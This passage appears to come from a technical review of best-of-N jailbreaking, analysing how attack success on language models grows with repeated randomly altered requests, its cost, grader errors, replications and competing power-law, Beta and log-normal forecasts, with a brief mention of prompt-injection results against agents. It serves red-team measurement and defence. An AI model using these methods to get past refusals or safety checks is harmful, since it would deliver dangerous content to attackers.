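The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Resampling was part of the reason. If a request had not succeeded within 1,000 attempts, its record contained no success to resample, so the simulated runs treated it as unbreakable. Hughes and colleagues tried giving such requests a small assumed chance of success. This reduced the error for GPT-4o from 5.0 points to 3.3 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 to 0.9, but it made the forecast for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with images 32 points too high.

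An error of five points is more serious for a defender than it sounds. If the forecast attack success rate for GPT-4o is 84% and the actual rate is 89%, the defender expects the model to resist 16% of the requests when it resists only 11%. The forecasts that were too low made the models look safer than they were.

### What makes an attempt succeed

Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times in its original wording, to separate the effect of the alterations from the effect of asking repeatedly. On two of the three strongest models, altering the text succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests as repeating it unchanged. On the third, it succeeded on 22 times as many.

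At temperature 0, repeating a request unchanged had almost no success on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, while altered requests still worked well. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the full attack's success rate by only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So most of the attack's variety comes from the input.

No particular alteration seems responsible for the successful jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues found no significant links between the alterations that worked and the content of the requests. When they gave the models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, the models also failed to distinguish between them.

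### Is a jailbreak a bug?

An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, so a developer can reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. A successful best-of-N prompt is much less reliable. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt 100 more times. Their introduction puts the rate of harmful answers at about 20%, while their detailed results give averages of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never.

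"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" concludes that the attack exploits randomness in the system and does not discover reliable patterns. But the attack does seem to find versions of a request that work much better than others. If the alteration made no difference, a prompt that had worked once would be no more likely to work again than any other version of the same request. For a request that took 1,000 attempts to break, that would be about one time in a thousand. Successful prompts worked again 20% or 30% of the time on average. Those averages include easy requests, but they are still far too high for luck alone. An attacker who has found a version that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of getting at least one more harmful answer in the next ten tries.

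The closest equivalent of a software bug here is a request with a certain per-attempt success probability, rather than an individual prompt that succeeds. Fixing it means lowering that probability, because blocking the exact text of one prompt would leave the attacker with countless other versions. The difficulty of a request is also more stable than the success of a prompt. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds, requests succeeded in much the same order (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 means an identical order). Between most pairs of models, the correlation was 0.6 to 0.8.

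Repeatability varies widely between prompts. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scored them for harm. For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all N attempts succeed, so its success rate falls as N grows. That is a sensible measure of a jailbreak's reliability, but ASR@N is the right measure for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can ignore the failures.

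### What the attack cost

Hughes and colleagues write that it cost only $9 to run 100 attempts on GPT-4o and reach an attack success rate of 50%. The $9 almost certainly covers all 159 requests, because their appendix gives $8.66 as a total cost, next to the success rate for the whole list.

The costs for other models support this reading. Grading made up 95% of the cost for cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so 100 attempts on a single request should cost roughly the same on either. But the appendix gives $3.21 for GPT-4o-mini and $21.67 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A gap that large makes sense if the figures cover the whole list of requests, because the attack stops retrying a request once an attempt succeeds. After 10,000 attempts, 5% of the requests had still not succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 36% on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

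The $9 is probably too low. The listed cost for GPT-4o is $8.66 for 100 attempts and exactly a hundred times that, $866, for 10,000. But the first hundred attempts on each request should cost more in total than a later hundred, because most requests have not yet been broken and are still being tried. Hughes and colleagues presumably took the average cost over a long run and scaled it down. The success rates suggest that the full run on GPT-4o took a little under 400,000 attempts, at roughly a quarter of a cent each. The first 100 attempts on every request would then have cost closer to $30.

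Even so, the attack was cheap. At a quarter of a cent each, 10,000 attempts on one stubborn request would cost about $25. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below $14,000, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a universal jailbreak has to work reliably on many requests.

### Grader errors and the definition of success

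Repeated sampling magnifies a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless answers. After 1,000 attempts on each request, it would report successful jailbreaks for about 63% of the requests even if the model had never given a harmful answer. These errors, plotted against the number of attempts, would form a curve much like that of real jailbreaks.

Errors of this kind can be far more common than one in a thousand. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, had two automatic graders check the same answers from a small open-weight model. One flagged 4.4% of the answers and the other 0.3%. In a blind check of a sample, human reviewers upheld only 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating requests into less common languages seemed to succeed 96% of the time when the grader looked for phrases of refusal,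 but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers. On one target, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

Hughes and colleagues avoided most of this by reading every flagged answer. They also set the attack to ignore flagged answers that were 50 words or shorter or that mostly repeated the request. Their remaining errors tend to make the ASR too low. The attack stopped at the first flagged answer, so if a human then rejected it, the request counted as unbroken even though more attempts might have succeeded. Nobody read the answers the grader passed as harmless.

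Their definition of success has the opposite effect, because it counts any answer that gives information relevant to the harmful request, even if the answer is incomplete. Hughes and colleagues say that most of the successful answers were comprehensive, and they defend the low bar by arguing that even fragments can be misused. But *Depth, Not Breadth* graded the successes of a different best-of-N attack by severity, and on two of its three models, only about a third of the requests on which the attack succeeded had drawn specific, usable instructions. On the third model, one of 15 had. An ASR of 78% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could have carried out 78% of the plans on the list.

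### Repetitions on later models

Other researchers have repeated the attack and found high success rates, mostly on small models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* used text alterations on 159 HarmBench requests. After 1,000 attempts, the ASR on GPT-4.1-mini (2025) was 92.6% with one automatic grader and 88.6% with another. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 97.6% and 88.0%. Hughes and colleagues had measured 85% on GPT-4o-mini after 1,000 attempts, but they used human review, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model was weaker.

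*Depth, Not Breadth* made 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests. Without added defences, the original alterations succeeded at least once on 89% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, 4.3% of individual attempts succeeded. If all the requests had been equally hard, that rate would have led to at least one success on nearly 99% of them.

The attack also succeeded against reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In a comment on the paper, Hughes reported an ASR of 69.2% for OpenAI's o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with near 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

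Biroli disputes the power law itself. He made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests to two small Qwen models, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing letters. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of settling. When he fitted a power law to the first 100 attempts, its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken at larger budgets were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and grader.

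This seriously challenges forecasting, but it challenges the original measurements less. Biroli calculates the exponent from the share of requests still unbroken, which agrees with −log(ASR) only once most requests have been broken, so his smallest exponents are not comparable with those of Hughes and colleagues. His targets were also much easier. By one grader's count, even the hardest request to the smaller model succeeded about once in 100 attempts, whereas half the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro had still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts. Both results could be correct if difficulty was distributed differently in the two experiments.

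Nobody appears to have published a best-of-N curve for a leading model of 2026. Biroli cites computing cost and the terms of service of commercial models as reasons for testing smaller ones. The closest evidence suggests that simple changes to the text now achieve much less. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never succeeded on either model, while attacks that persuaded the model or adapted to its answers accounted for well over 90% of the confirmed jailbreaks. But the study did not measure how success grows over thousands of random alterations, and a success rate that is near zero on one attempt can become substantial after 10,000 attempts, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

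HarmBench has also been public for years, so developers could have trained newer models to refuse its requests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, tested this by training two older models on those requests. Attacks still succeeded against them 32.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% against the best newer models. The newer models also did better on a fresh set of requests, so most of their improvement seems real. The improvement was uneven, though, and the success rate reached 63% on DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B.

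Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results by number of attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. In a restricted coding environment, it never succeeded in 200 attempts. Two points cannot establish a power law, but fitting one to the graphical-interface results gives b ≈ 0.37, well within the range for the models Hughes and colleagues tested.

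## Why success on many requests can look like a power law

The power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their jailbreaks is surprising because the formula for one target predicts that the chance of failure falls much faster. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p = 1/1000, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. Over a similar tenfold increase in attempts, −log(ASR) for the whole list of requests typically fell by only about half.

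In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) described and explained this puzzle. They reanalysed the jailbreak data and data from Pythia, a family of small open-weight models that had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. On any single request or problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Only the average across requests or problems followed a power law, so the explanation had to lie in how their difficulty varies.

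### An example with three requests

The table covers three requests with per-attempt success probabilities of 1/10, 1/1000 and 1/100,000. It shows the chance that each is still unbroken after N attempts, the average of those chances, and −log(ASR) for the three requests together.

| N | p = 1/10 | p = 1/1000 | p = 1/100,000 | Average unbroken | −log(ASR) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% | 96.6% | 3.39 |
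| 10 | 34.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 78.0% | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90.5% | 99.9% | 63.5% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 99.0% | 45.3% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 90.5% | 30.2% | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 36.8% | 12.3% | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.00002 |

Once N passes 1/p, each request's −log(ASR) drops to nearly zero within about two rows of the table. But the average falls slowly. From 10 to 10,000 attempts, every tenfold increase divides it by between 1.5 and 1.7, which is close to a straight line on log-log axes, with an exponent b of about 0.2. The decline is slow because when one request starts to succeed reliably, a much harder one still has a success rate near zero.

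After 100,000 attempts, no harder request remains to keep the average high, so the curve drops exponentially, as it does for a single request.

### The hard tail sets the exponent

For a long list, a density f(p) can describe how difficulty varies: the share of requests with p in a narrow range is f(p) times the width of the range. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that −log(ASR@N) falls as N^(−b) for large N if and only if f(p) is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. (The "only if" direction needs some mild conditions on f.)

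The first direction takes only a few lines. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When N is large, only requests with very small p contribute. For those, (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−pN), and f(p) is about C·p^(b−1) for some constant C. Substituting x = pN gives

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−b) ∫ x^(b−1) e^(−x) dx = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b), for x from 0 to infinity

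The remaining integral is the gamma function, Γ(b), which doesn't depend on N. Once most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, so −log(ASR) follows the same power law.

Conversely, the curve can follow a power law only if the number of requests with p below a given level does too. After N attempts on each request, most of those still unbroken have p below about 1/N, so the curve tracks how many requests fall below each level. With b = 0.3, half as many requests have p below 1/1000 as below 1/100, and with b = 1, a tenth as many do. When b is smaller, more of the requests are very hard to break, and the attacker progresses more slowly.

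Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for every request and problem and found roughly this shape for most models. But 10,000 attempts are too few to measure a p far below 1/10,000, so the estimates leave out the very small values of p that matter most for the theorem.

The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, whose −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within its budget, so Llama had no hard tail. Its curve resembled the last rows of the three-request table.

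Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a list of requests would have a power-law tail. People who build benchmarks may deliberately vary the difficulty so that the items aren't all too easy or all too hard. Researchers may also pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. If either is right, the exponent depends partly on the list, and a developer can lower b by adding fifty very hard requests, without changing the model.

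### Forecasting from a short test

A tester who can make only 100 attempts on each request may want to predict the success rate at 10,000. The usual method is to fit a straight line to the early part of the curve and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. For example, ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally noisy, but the success rates at 50 and 100 attempts come from the same data, and some points are noisier than others.

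The early part of a curve can also have a different slope from the rest. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts is 0.9·N^(−0.5) + 0.01·N^(−0.1). The first term dominates up to 100 attempts, and a line through that range forecasts that about 0.1% will be unsolved after a million. The actual share is 0.34%, because by then the second term is larger. A small group of hard problems, barely visible in the short test, makes the forecast too low by a factor of about three.

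Kazdan and colleagues also report regressions that predicted success rates above 100%. The formula they give fits a line to the logarithm of the success rate, so its predictions can exceed 100%. This criticism doesn't apply to Hughes and colleagues, whose formula, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), always keeps the rate below 100%.

The theorem suggests a better method, which is to estimate how p varies across requests and calculate the curve from that. This is difficult when some requests never succeed in the test, because after 100 failures in a row, p could be 1/200 or 1/200,000. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution that puts the right number of requests in this unresolved group. On simulated data with a known exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit. But those data followed a power law by construction, which made the test easy. In the later paper, which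 shares several authors with theirs, the method consistently underestimated success at large N.

Kazdan and colleagues replaced it with a fit based on the Beta distribution, building on an earlier model by their co-author Noam Levi. The Beta distribution has a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where α controls the shape near p = 0 (the hard requests) and β the shape near p = 1 (the easy ones). When p is close to zero, only the first factor matters, so by the theorem the curve follows a power law with b = α. The fit uses the counts of successes and attempts directly, so it treats no successes in 100 attempts as evidence that p is small, not as proof that p is zero.

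They also changed how the tester allocates attempts. Each attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. A long-range forecast barely changes if an easy problem's p is 0.75 rather than 0.25, so extra attempts on it would be wasted. Across jailbreaking, mathematics and coding data, their forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. They could not easily tell how much of the gain came from the new sampling, and they warn that frontier developers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond 10,000 attempts.

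### SABER

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* applies the Beta distribution to jailbreaks under the name SABER. For large N its law is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

The version that worked best starts from the success rate measured at a small budget n and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

If 25% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the forecast after 1,000 attempts is 25% × 0.1^0.37, or about 11% still unbroken. Starting from the measured rate partly corrects for the mismatch between the Beta distribution and the real requests.

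The experiment combined three attacks, two models and two automatic graders. From 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline was weak because it takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, so it treats every request that failed all 100 times as unbreakable. The measured ASR was also above 98% in five of the 12 combinations, which left little room for forecast error.

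Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which made the model look safer than it was. The worst was for random text alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER forecast that 82.5% of requests would be broken and one grader found that 88.6% were. A defender using that forecast would have expected 17.5% of requests to remain unbroken, but only 11.4% did. In a statistical test of whether the Beta distribution fits, nine combinations passed, one was borderline, and two failed.

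SABER explains why random alterations of the text soon overtook the model trained to write jailbreaks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one of the graders, the fitted values were α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for the trained attacker, and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for the random alterations. The average success rate on the first attempt is the mean of the Beta distribution, α/(α + β), which is 27% for the trained attacker and 15% for the random alterations. But the share of unbroken requests falls as N^(−0.16) for the trained attacker and faster, as N^(−0.37), for the random alterations. The two fitted curves cross after about nine attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 75% for the trained attacker and 93% for the random alterations.

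The trained attacker succeeded easily on many requests and made little progress on the rest. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt would worry about the wrong one here, at least if attackers can make a few dozen attempts.

The same law can be turned round to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate τ:

N ≈ n·[(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

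SABER's estimates for reaching 95% were 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The estimates were based on 200 attempts per request, so none extrapolated far. Over longer ranges, the power 1/α magnifies small errors in α. For the random alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, α was 0.37 with one grader and 0.31 with the other. Cutting the share of unbroken requests tenfold would take about 500 times as many attempts with the first value, and about 1,700 times as many with the second.

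The paper says in one place that risk grows quickly when α is small and slowly when α is large. Its own formula implies the opposite, because a smaller α means that more requests have a very low chance of success on each attempt.

### Requests that never succeed

Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance of success, so ASR@N eventually approaches 100%. Some requests may really have a p of exactly zero. If a share π of them does, the ASR levels off at 1 − π, and SABER's law becomes

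ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)·(1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α))

A model that samples at temperature 1 from all possible continuations gives every text some probability, however tiny. A p of exactly zero therefore requires something else, such as a filter that always blocks the answer or a sampling rule that discards unlikely continuations. In practice, a small enough p is little different from zero, because an attacker with a million attempts would almost certainly fail on a request with a p of one in a trillion.

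Whether a request's p is zero or only very small can matter a great deal, but testing cannot settle it. A request with a p of one in a million has a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 attempts, so it will almost always look the same as one with a p of zero. In Biroli's experiments, 39 of 400 requests to one model and 43 of 400 to another survived 10,000 attempts when both graders had to agree that an answer was harmful. He sets a minimum difficulty for each of these requests but no maximum. This is better than dropping the request, which makes the model look weaker than it is, or calling the request unbreakable.

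### From a power law to exponential decline

The theorem requires a supply of ever harder requests. If every request has at least some minimum p, the power law has to end.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack creates such a minimum. They took models from the Llama and OLMo families and added strings of text that existing attack methods had optimized to weaken refusals. They then sampled many answers to each request. Without the added text, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power law. With it, the share fell roughly as

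1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−b)·e^(−μN)

where μ is close to the smallest p of any request. The second factor appears because a request with p of at least μ survives N attempts with a probability of at most about e^(−μN). The first factor describes how many requests lie just above the minimum. If μ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary power law.

The effect of a small μ is hard to see at first. With b = 0.3 and μ = 1/10,000, the second factor lowers the share of unbroken requests by 1% after 100 attempts, 63% after 10,000, and almost 100% after 100,000.

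Halder and colleagues support this with a mathematical model from the physics of disordered materials. In their model, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added text makes the unsafe clusters more likely. If this effect is weak, some requests stay almost perfectly safe, but if it is strong, even the safest request has a fixed chance of getting a harmful answer. The stronger language model in their comparison, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed a power law under attack, but Llama 3.2 3B did not.

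But any finite list of requests has a smallest p, whatever the attack. The three-request example also ends in an exponential drop, even though no attack imposed a minimum on p. Researchers who observe the drop therefore still have to establish whether the minimum is a property of the model or only of the hardest request they happened to include.

### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli favours the second explanation. He took random subsets of his 400 requests and found that the exponential drop began later in larger subsets, as it would if the hardest request in each subset caused it. With all 400 requests, the drop began after roughly 100 attempts for the smaller of his two main Qwen models.

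Biroli's own check of the graders shows that at least part of the early drop came from grading errors. The 20 hardest requests determine where the drop begins, and on these a human review upheld only two of 97 flags that one grader had raised alone. That grader wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests, enough to make each request appear to break after about 70 attempts. With the stricter grader, Biroli's model put the drop at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

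Biroli's larger claim is that there was no fixed exponent even before the drop. In his model, each request has a barrier against harmful answers, and each random change to the text raises or lowers the height an answer must clear. The success probability falls exponentially with this height. If barriers follow a bell curve across requests, so does the logarithm of p, and p therefore has a log-normal distribution.

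A log-normal hard tail thins out faster than any power law. In a power-law tail, each tenfold drop in p leaves the same fraction of requests, for example half. In a log-normal tail it might leave half, then a third, then a tenth. The share of unbroken requests after N attempts is the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) over the barriers E, and for large N its local exponent is roughly

ln(N × median p)/σ²

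where σ is the standard deviation of ln p. The exponent therefore keeps rising with the logarithm of N and never settles.

The best evidence comes from the larger Qwen model, where no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share before 5,000 attempts. The table gives that model's local exponent under the stricter grader. The last column shows a Beta law with parameters chosen to match the first and last measurements.

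| N | Measured | Biroli's log-normal law | Beta law through both ends |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

A rising exponent alone does not refute an eventual power law, because the exponent of a Beta law also rises before it levels off at α. But here the Beta law's exponent rises too early and then flattens, while the measured exponent climbs steadily, much as it would under the log-normal law.

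The log-normal law also gave better forecasts. Biroli fitted each law to results from 100 alterations of each request, then compared its predictions with the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. Across the two models and three ways of grading, the log-normal law was off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 on average, and the Beta law by 1.25 to 1.94. The log-normal law also did better on requests left out of the fit. But the fit used 300 answers to each alteration, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as in the test it was predicting. On a second list of requests, where the stricter grading left many unbroken after nearly 2,000 attempts, all the laws predicted the results about equally well.

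For the larger commercial models, whether the exponent stays constant depends on which quantity is plotted. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exponent of −log(ASR) was nearly constant from 100 to 10,000 attempts, but the exponent of the unbroken share, the quantity Biroli uses, rose from 0.20 in the first tenfold step to 0.23 in the second. The exponent of the unbroken share rose for five of the six models in the earlier table, all except Claude 3 Opus. These results are compatible with a power law, a log-normal law and several others.

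Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measured how the success of four kinds of attack varied with the computing power the attacker used. They fitted yet another kind of curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling.

### What each form forecasts for a million attempts

Suppose that after a tester makes 100 attempts on each request, half the requests are still unbroken. Suppose the unbroken share has a local exponent of 0.3 at that point, so the next doubling of attempts would cut it by about a fifth. The table extrapolates this result to a million attempts per request. Every row has the same unbroken share and local exponent at N = 100 and differs only in the assumed form.

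| Assumed form | Unbroken after a million attempts each | Attempts per request for an ASR of 99% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saturating exponential | 43% | never |
| Beta distribution, with 20% of requests at p = 0 | 20% | never |
| Beta distribution | 2.1% | 9 million |
| Power law in −log(ASR) | 1.3% | 1.8 million |
| Log-normal distribution | 0.02% | 40,000 |
| Beta distribution, with no p below 1/100,000 | 0.0001% | 140,000 |

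The tester would have trouble choosing between these curves, because below 100 attempts they all stay within six percentage points of the plain Beta curve. With a list of 159 requests, the choice of requests alone gives an ASR near 50% a standard error of four points. Yet a developer who assumed a Beta distribution would expect an attacker to need 9 million attempts per request to reach a 99% ASR, while one who assumed a log-normal distribution would expect 40,000. With only 100 attempts per request, the tester also could not confirm or rule out the assumption that 20% of requests are unbreakable, or the assumed minimum of 1/100,000.

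The plain Beta and log-normal forecasts are the most useful pair to compare because both have done well in real tests. They differ by a factor of more than 100 in the share of requests still unbroken after a million attempts, and more than 200 in the budget needed to break 99% of requests.

More data narrows the gap between the forecasts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Beta law and a log-normal law can both match the measured results at 100 and 10,000 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, they put the share of requests still unbroken at 36% and 39%, and the measured share was 37%. At a million attempts, they predict 8% and 4%, which is still a twofold difference, but the forecast extends only 100 times beyond the data instead of 10,000 times.

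## The two laws on one scale: what each counts and what the next success costs

Fuzzing's logarithmic law and the power law of best-of-N jailbreaking both come from 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n, the chance that n attempts trigger failure i at least once. Böhme and Falk add these chances over all bugs. ASR@N, as Hughes and colleagues measured it, estimates their average over a list of requests. Dividing a sum by the length of the list doesn't change the shape of its curve, so the difference between the laws must come from how pᵢ varies among bugs and among requests.

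The budgets differ because one input to a program can trigger any of its bugs, while a jailbreak attempt targets a single request. In fuzzing, n therefore counts all the inputs, but an attacker who wants N tries at each of 159 requests may need up to 159 × N attempts.

### One family of curves

The following derivation combines the two papers' formulas with the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, which links the exponent b to the hard tail. Neither paper contains this derivation.

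Suppose that the number of targets (bugs or requests) with p in a narrow range is c·p^(b−1) times the width of the range, where c is a constant. After n attempts, a search has found most of the targets with p above 1/n and few of the others. The number found is therefore roughly

c ∫ p^(b−1) dp = c·(1 − n^(−b))/b, for p from 1/n to 1

If b is positive, there are c/b targets in all, and the share still missing is about n^(−b), which is the power law of jailbreaking. The number found is therefore about c·(1 − n^(−b))/b, which approaches c·ln n, the logarithmic law of fuzzing, as b approaches zero. At b = 0, the density is c/p and the exact number found is c·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or about c·(ln n + 0.58).

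When b is negative, there are so many hard targets that the number found grows as a positive power of n. In the earlier example, where a bug's probability falls with the square of its rank, b is −0.5. The freetype results, where the number of paths found grew about as fast as the number of inputs for a long time, also correspond to a negative b.

| b | Targets in each lower tenfold band of p | Finds from each doubling of attempts |
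|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2 times as many as in the band above | 1.4 times as many as from the doubling before |
| 0 (logarithmic law) | the same number | the same number |
| 0.28 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | about half as many | 18% fewer |
| 1 | a tenth as many | half as many |

A density of c/p cannot continue all the way to p = 0, because every tenfold band of p contains the same number of targets, and infinitely many bands would mean infinitely many targets. There must be a hardest bug, with some smallest probability p_min. Schaeffer and colleagues treat this case as the "reciprocal" distribution and show that −log of the average success rate eventually falls as (1 − p_min)^k/k, where k is the number of attempts. This exponential decline takes over after about 1/p_min attempts, and the logarithmic law describes the long stretch before that.

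The measurements for Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely distinguish b = 0 from b = 0.28. Its ASR was 41.2% after 100 attempts and 78.0% after 10,000. A logarithmic curve through these points gives 59.6% at 1,000 attempts, and a power law in −log(ASR) gives 62.5%. The published figure is 62.7%.

### The cost of one more success

On a fixed list of requests, a power law is worse for an attacker than an "exponential cost", despite the names. Under the logarithmic law, each doubling of attempts adds a constant number of finds. Under the power law, each doubling reduces −log(ASR) by a constant fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), which is about 18% when b is 0.28. Once most requests have succeeded, each doubling breaks about 18% of the remaining requests, which is a smaller number each time.

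Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two published points can illustrate the cost. They give −log(ASR) values of 0.887 and 0.248, so b = ln(0.887/0.248)/ln 100 ≈ 0.28. The number of attempts per request needed to reach a success rate τ is then

N = 10,000 × [0.248/(−log τ)]^(1/b)

This comes to about 220,000 attempts per request for an ASR of 90% and about 3 million for 95%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack may eventually jailbreak any request, but on this curve an ASR of 99% would take about a billion attempts per request. By comparison, more than half of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts had done so within the first 100.

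The next table uses the same curve to show the effort needed to break one more of the 159 requests. For comparison, the last two columns use the logarithmic curve through the same two points.

| Requests broken | Attempts per request, power law | Factor for the next request | Attempts per request, logarithmic | Factor for the next request |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66 | 100 | 1.06 | 100 | 1.08 |
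| 124 | 10,000 | 1.13 | 10,000 | 1.08 |
| 143 | 220,000 | 1.28 | 45,000 | 1.08 |
| 151 | 3 million | 1.6 | 84,000 | 1.08 |
| 157 | 480 million | 12 | 134,000 | 1.08 |

Under the power law, breaking one more request takes 13% more attempts once each request has had 10,000. When only two requests remain unbroken, breaking one of them takes 12 times as many attempts. Under the logarithmic curve, each additional request never takes more than 8% more attempts, and all of them would be broken at about 160,000 attempts per request.

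So exponential growth in effort can be mild. It looked severe in fuzzing because each doubling of machines exposed less than one new vulnerability in the test suite, so finding the next one took more than twice as many machines. Here, a doubling along the logarithmic curve breaks almost nine more requests. The severity depends on how many targets there are at each level of difficulty, and whether that number shrinks as the search goes on.

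All these budgets are illustrations. Hughes and colleagues checked their forecasts over a single tenfold increase, whereas the figure for 95% lies 300 times beyond their data. Other laws fit the same two points and give different answers:

| Assumed form | Attempts per request for 90% | For 95% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-normal distribution of p | 100,000 | 550,000 |
| Power law in −log(ASR) | 220,000 | 3 million |
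| Beta distribution of p | 370,000 | 9 million |

Biroli would choose the first row, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* would support the last. The published success rate at 100 attempts is also probably too high because of the resampling described earlier. If the true rate was 31%, the power law predicts that reaching 90% would take about 130,000 attempts and reaching 95% about 1.1 million.

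*Depth, Not Breadth* fitted its results for 100 attempts with a Beta distribution plus a share of unbreakable requests. The fit did not reproduce the measured rates, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about larger budgets.

### Known requests and unknown bugs

Böhme and Falk find that rediscovering known bugs takes much less work than finding new ones. A best-of-N attacker seems to have the easier task, because the attacker knows which request to get answered and can recognize an answer. Sending attempts twice as fast halves the expected wait, and the difficulty of the other 158 requests doesn't matter. The power law describes an attacker who is trying to break as much of the list as possible, or one who knows nothing about a request's difficulty except that it came from such a list.

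The list also has a known length, whereas the number of bugs in a program is unknown. Böhme had introduced the idea of bugs as species in *STADS* (2018), borrowing methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. The paper warns that the number found so far always underestimates the total, and that no good estimate is possible when many remain undiscovered.

Böhme and Falk's own data provide the strongest evidence for the opposite reading. Their test suite of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, is a fixed list of targets with a budget for each, like HarmBench's 159 requests. Dividing the vulnerability counts by 25 would turn them into success rates. Böhme and Falk also confirmed that the discovery curves of the individual vulnerabilities add up to the straight line on a logarithmic axis. Exponential cost therefore arises when targets differ widely in difficulty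 and a tester counts successes across them, even if every bug is known in advance.

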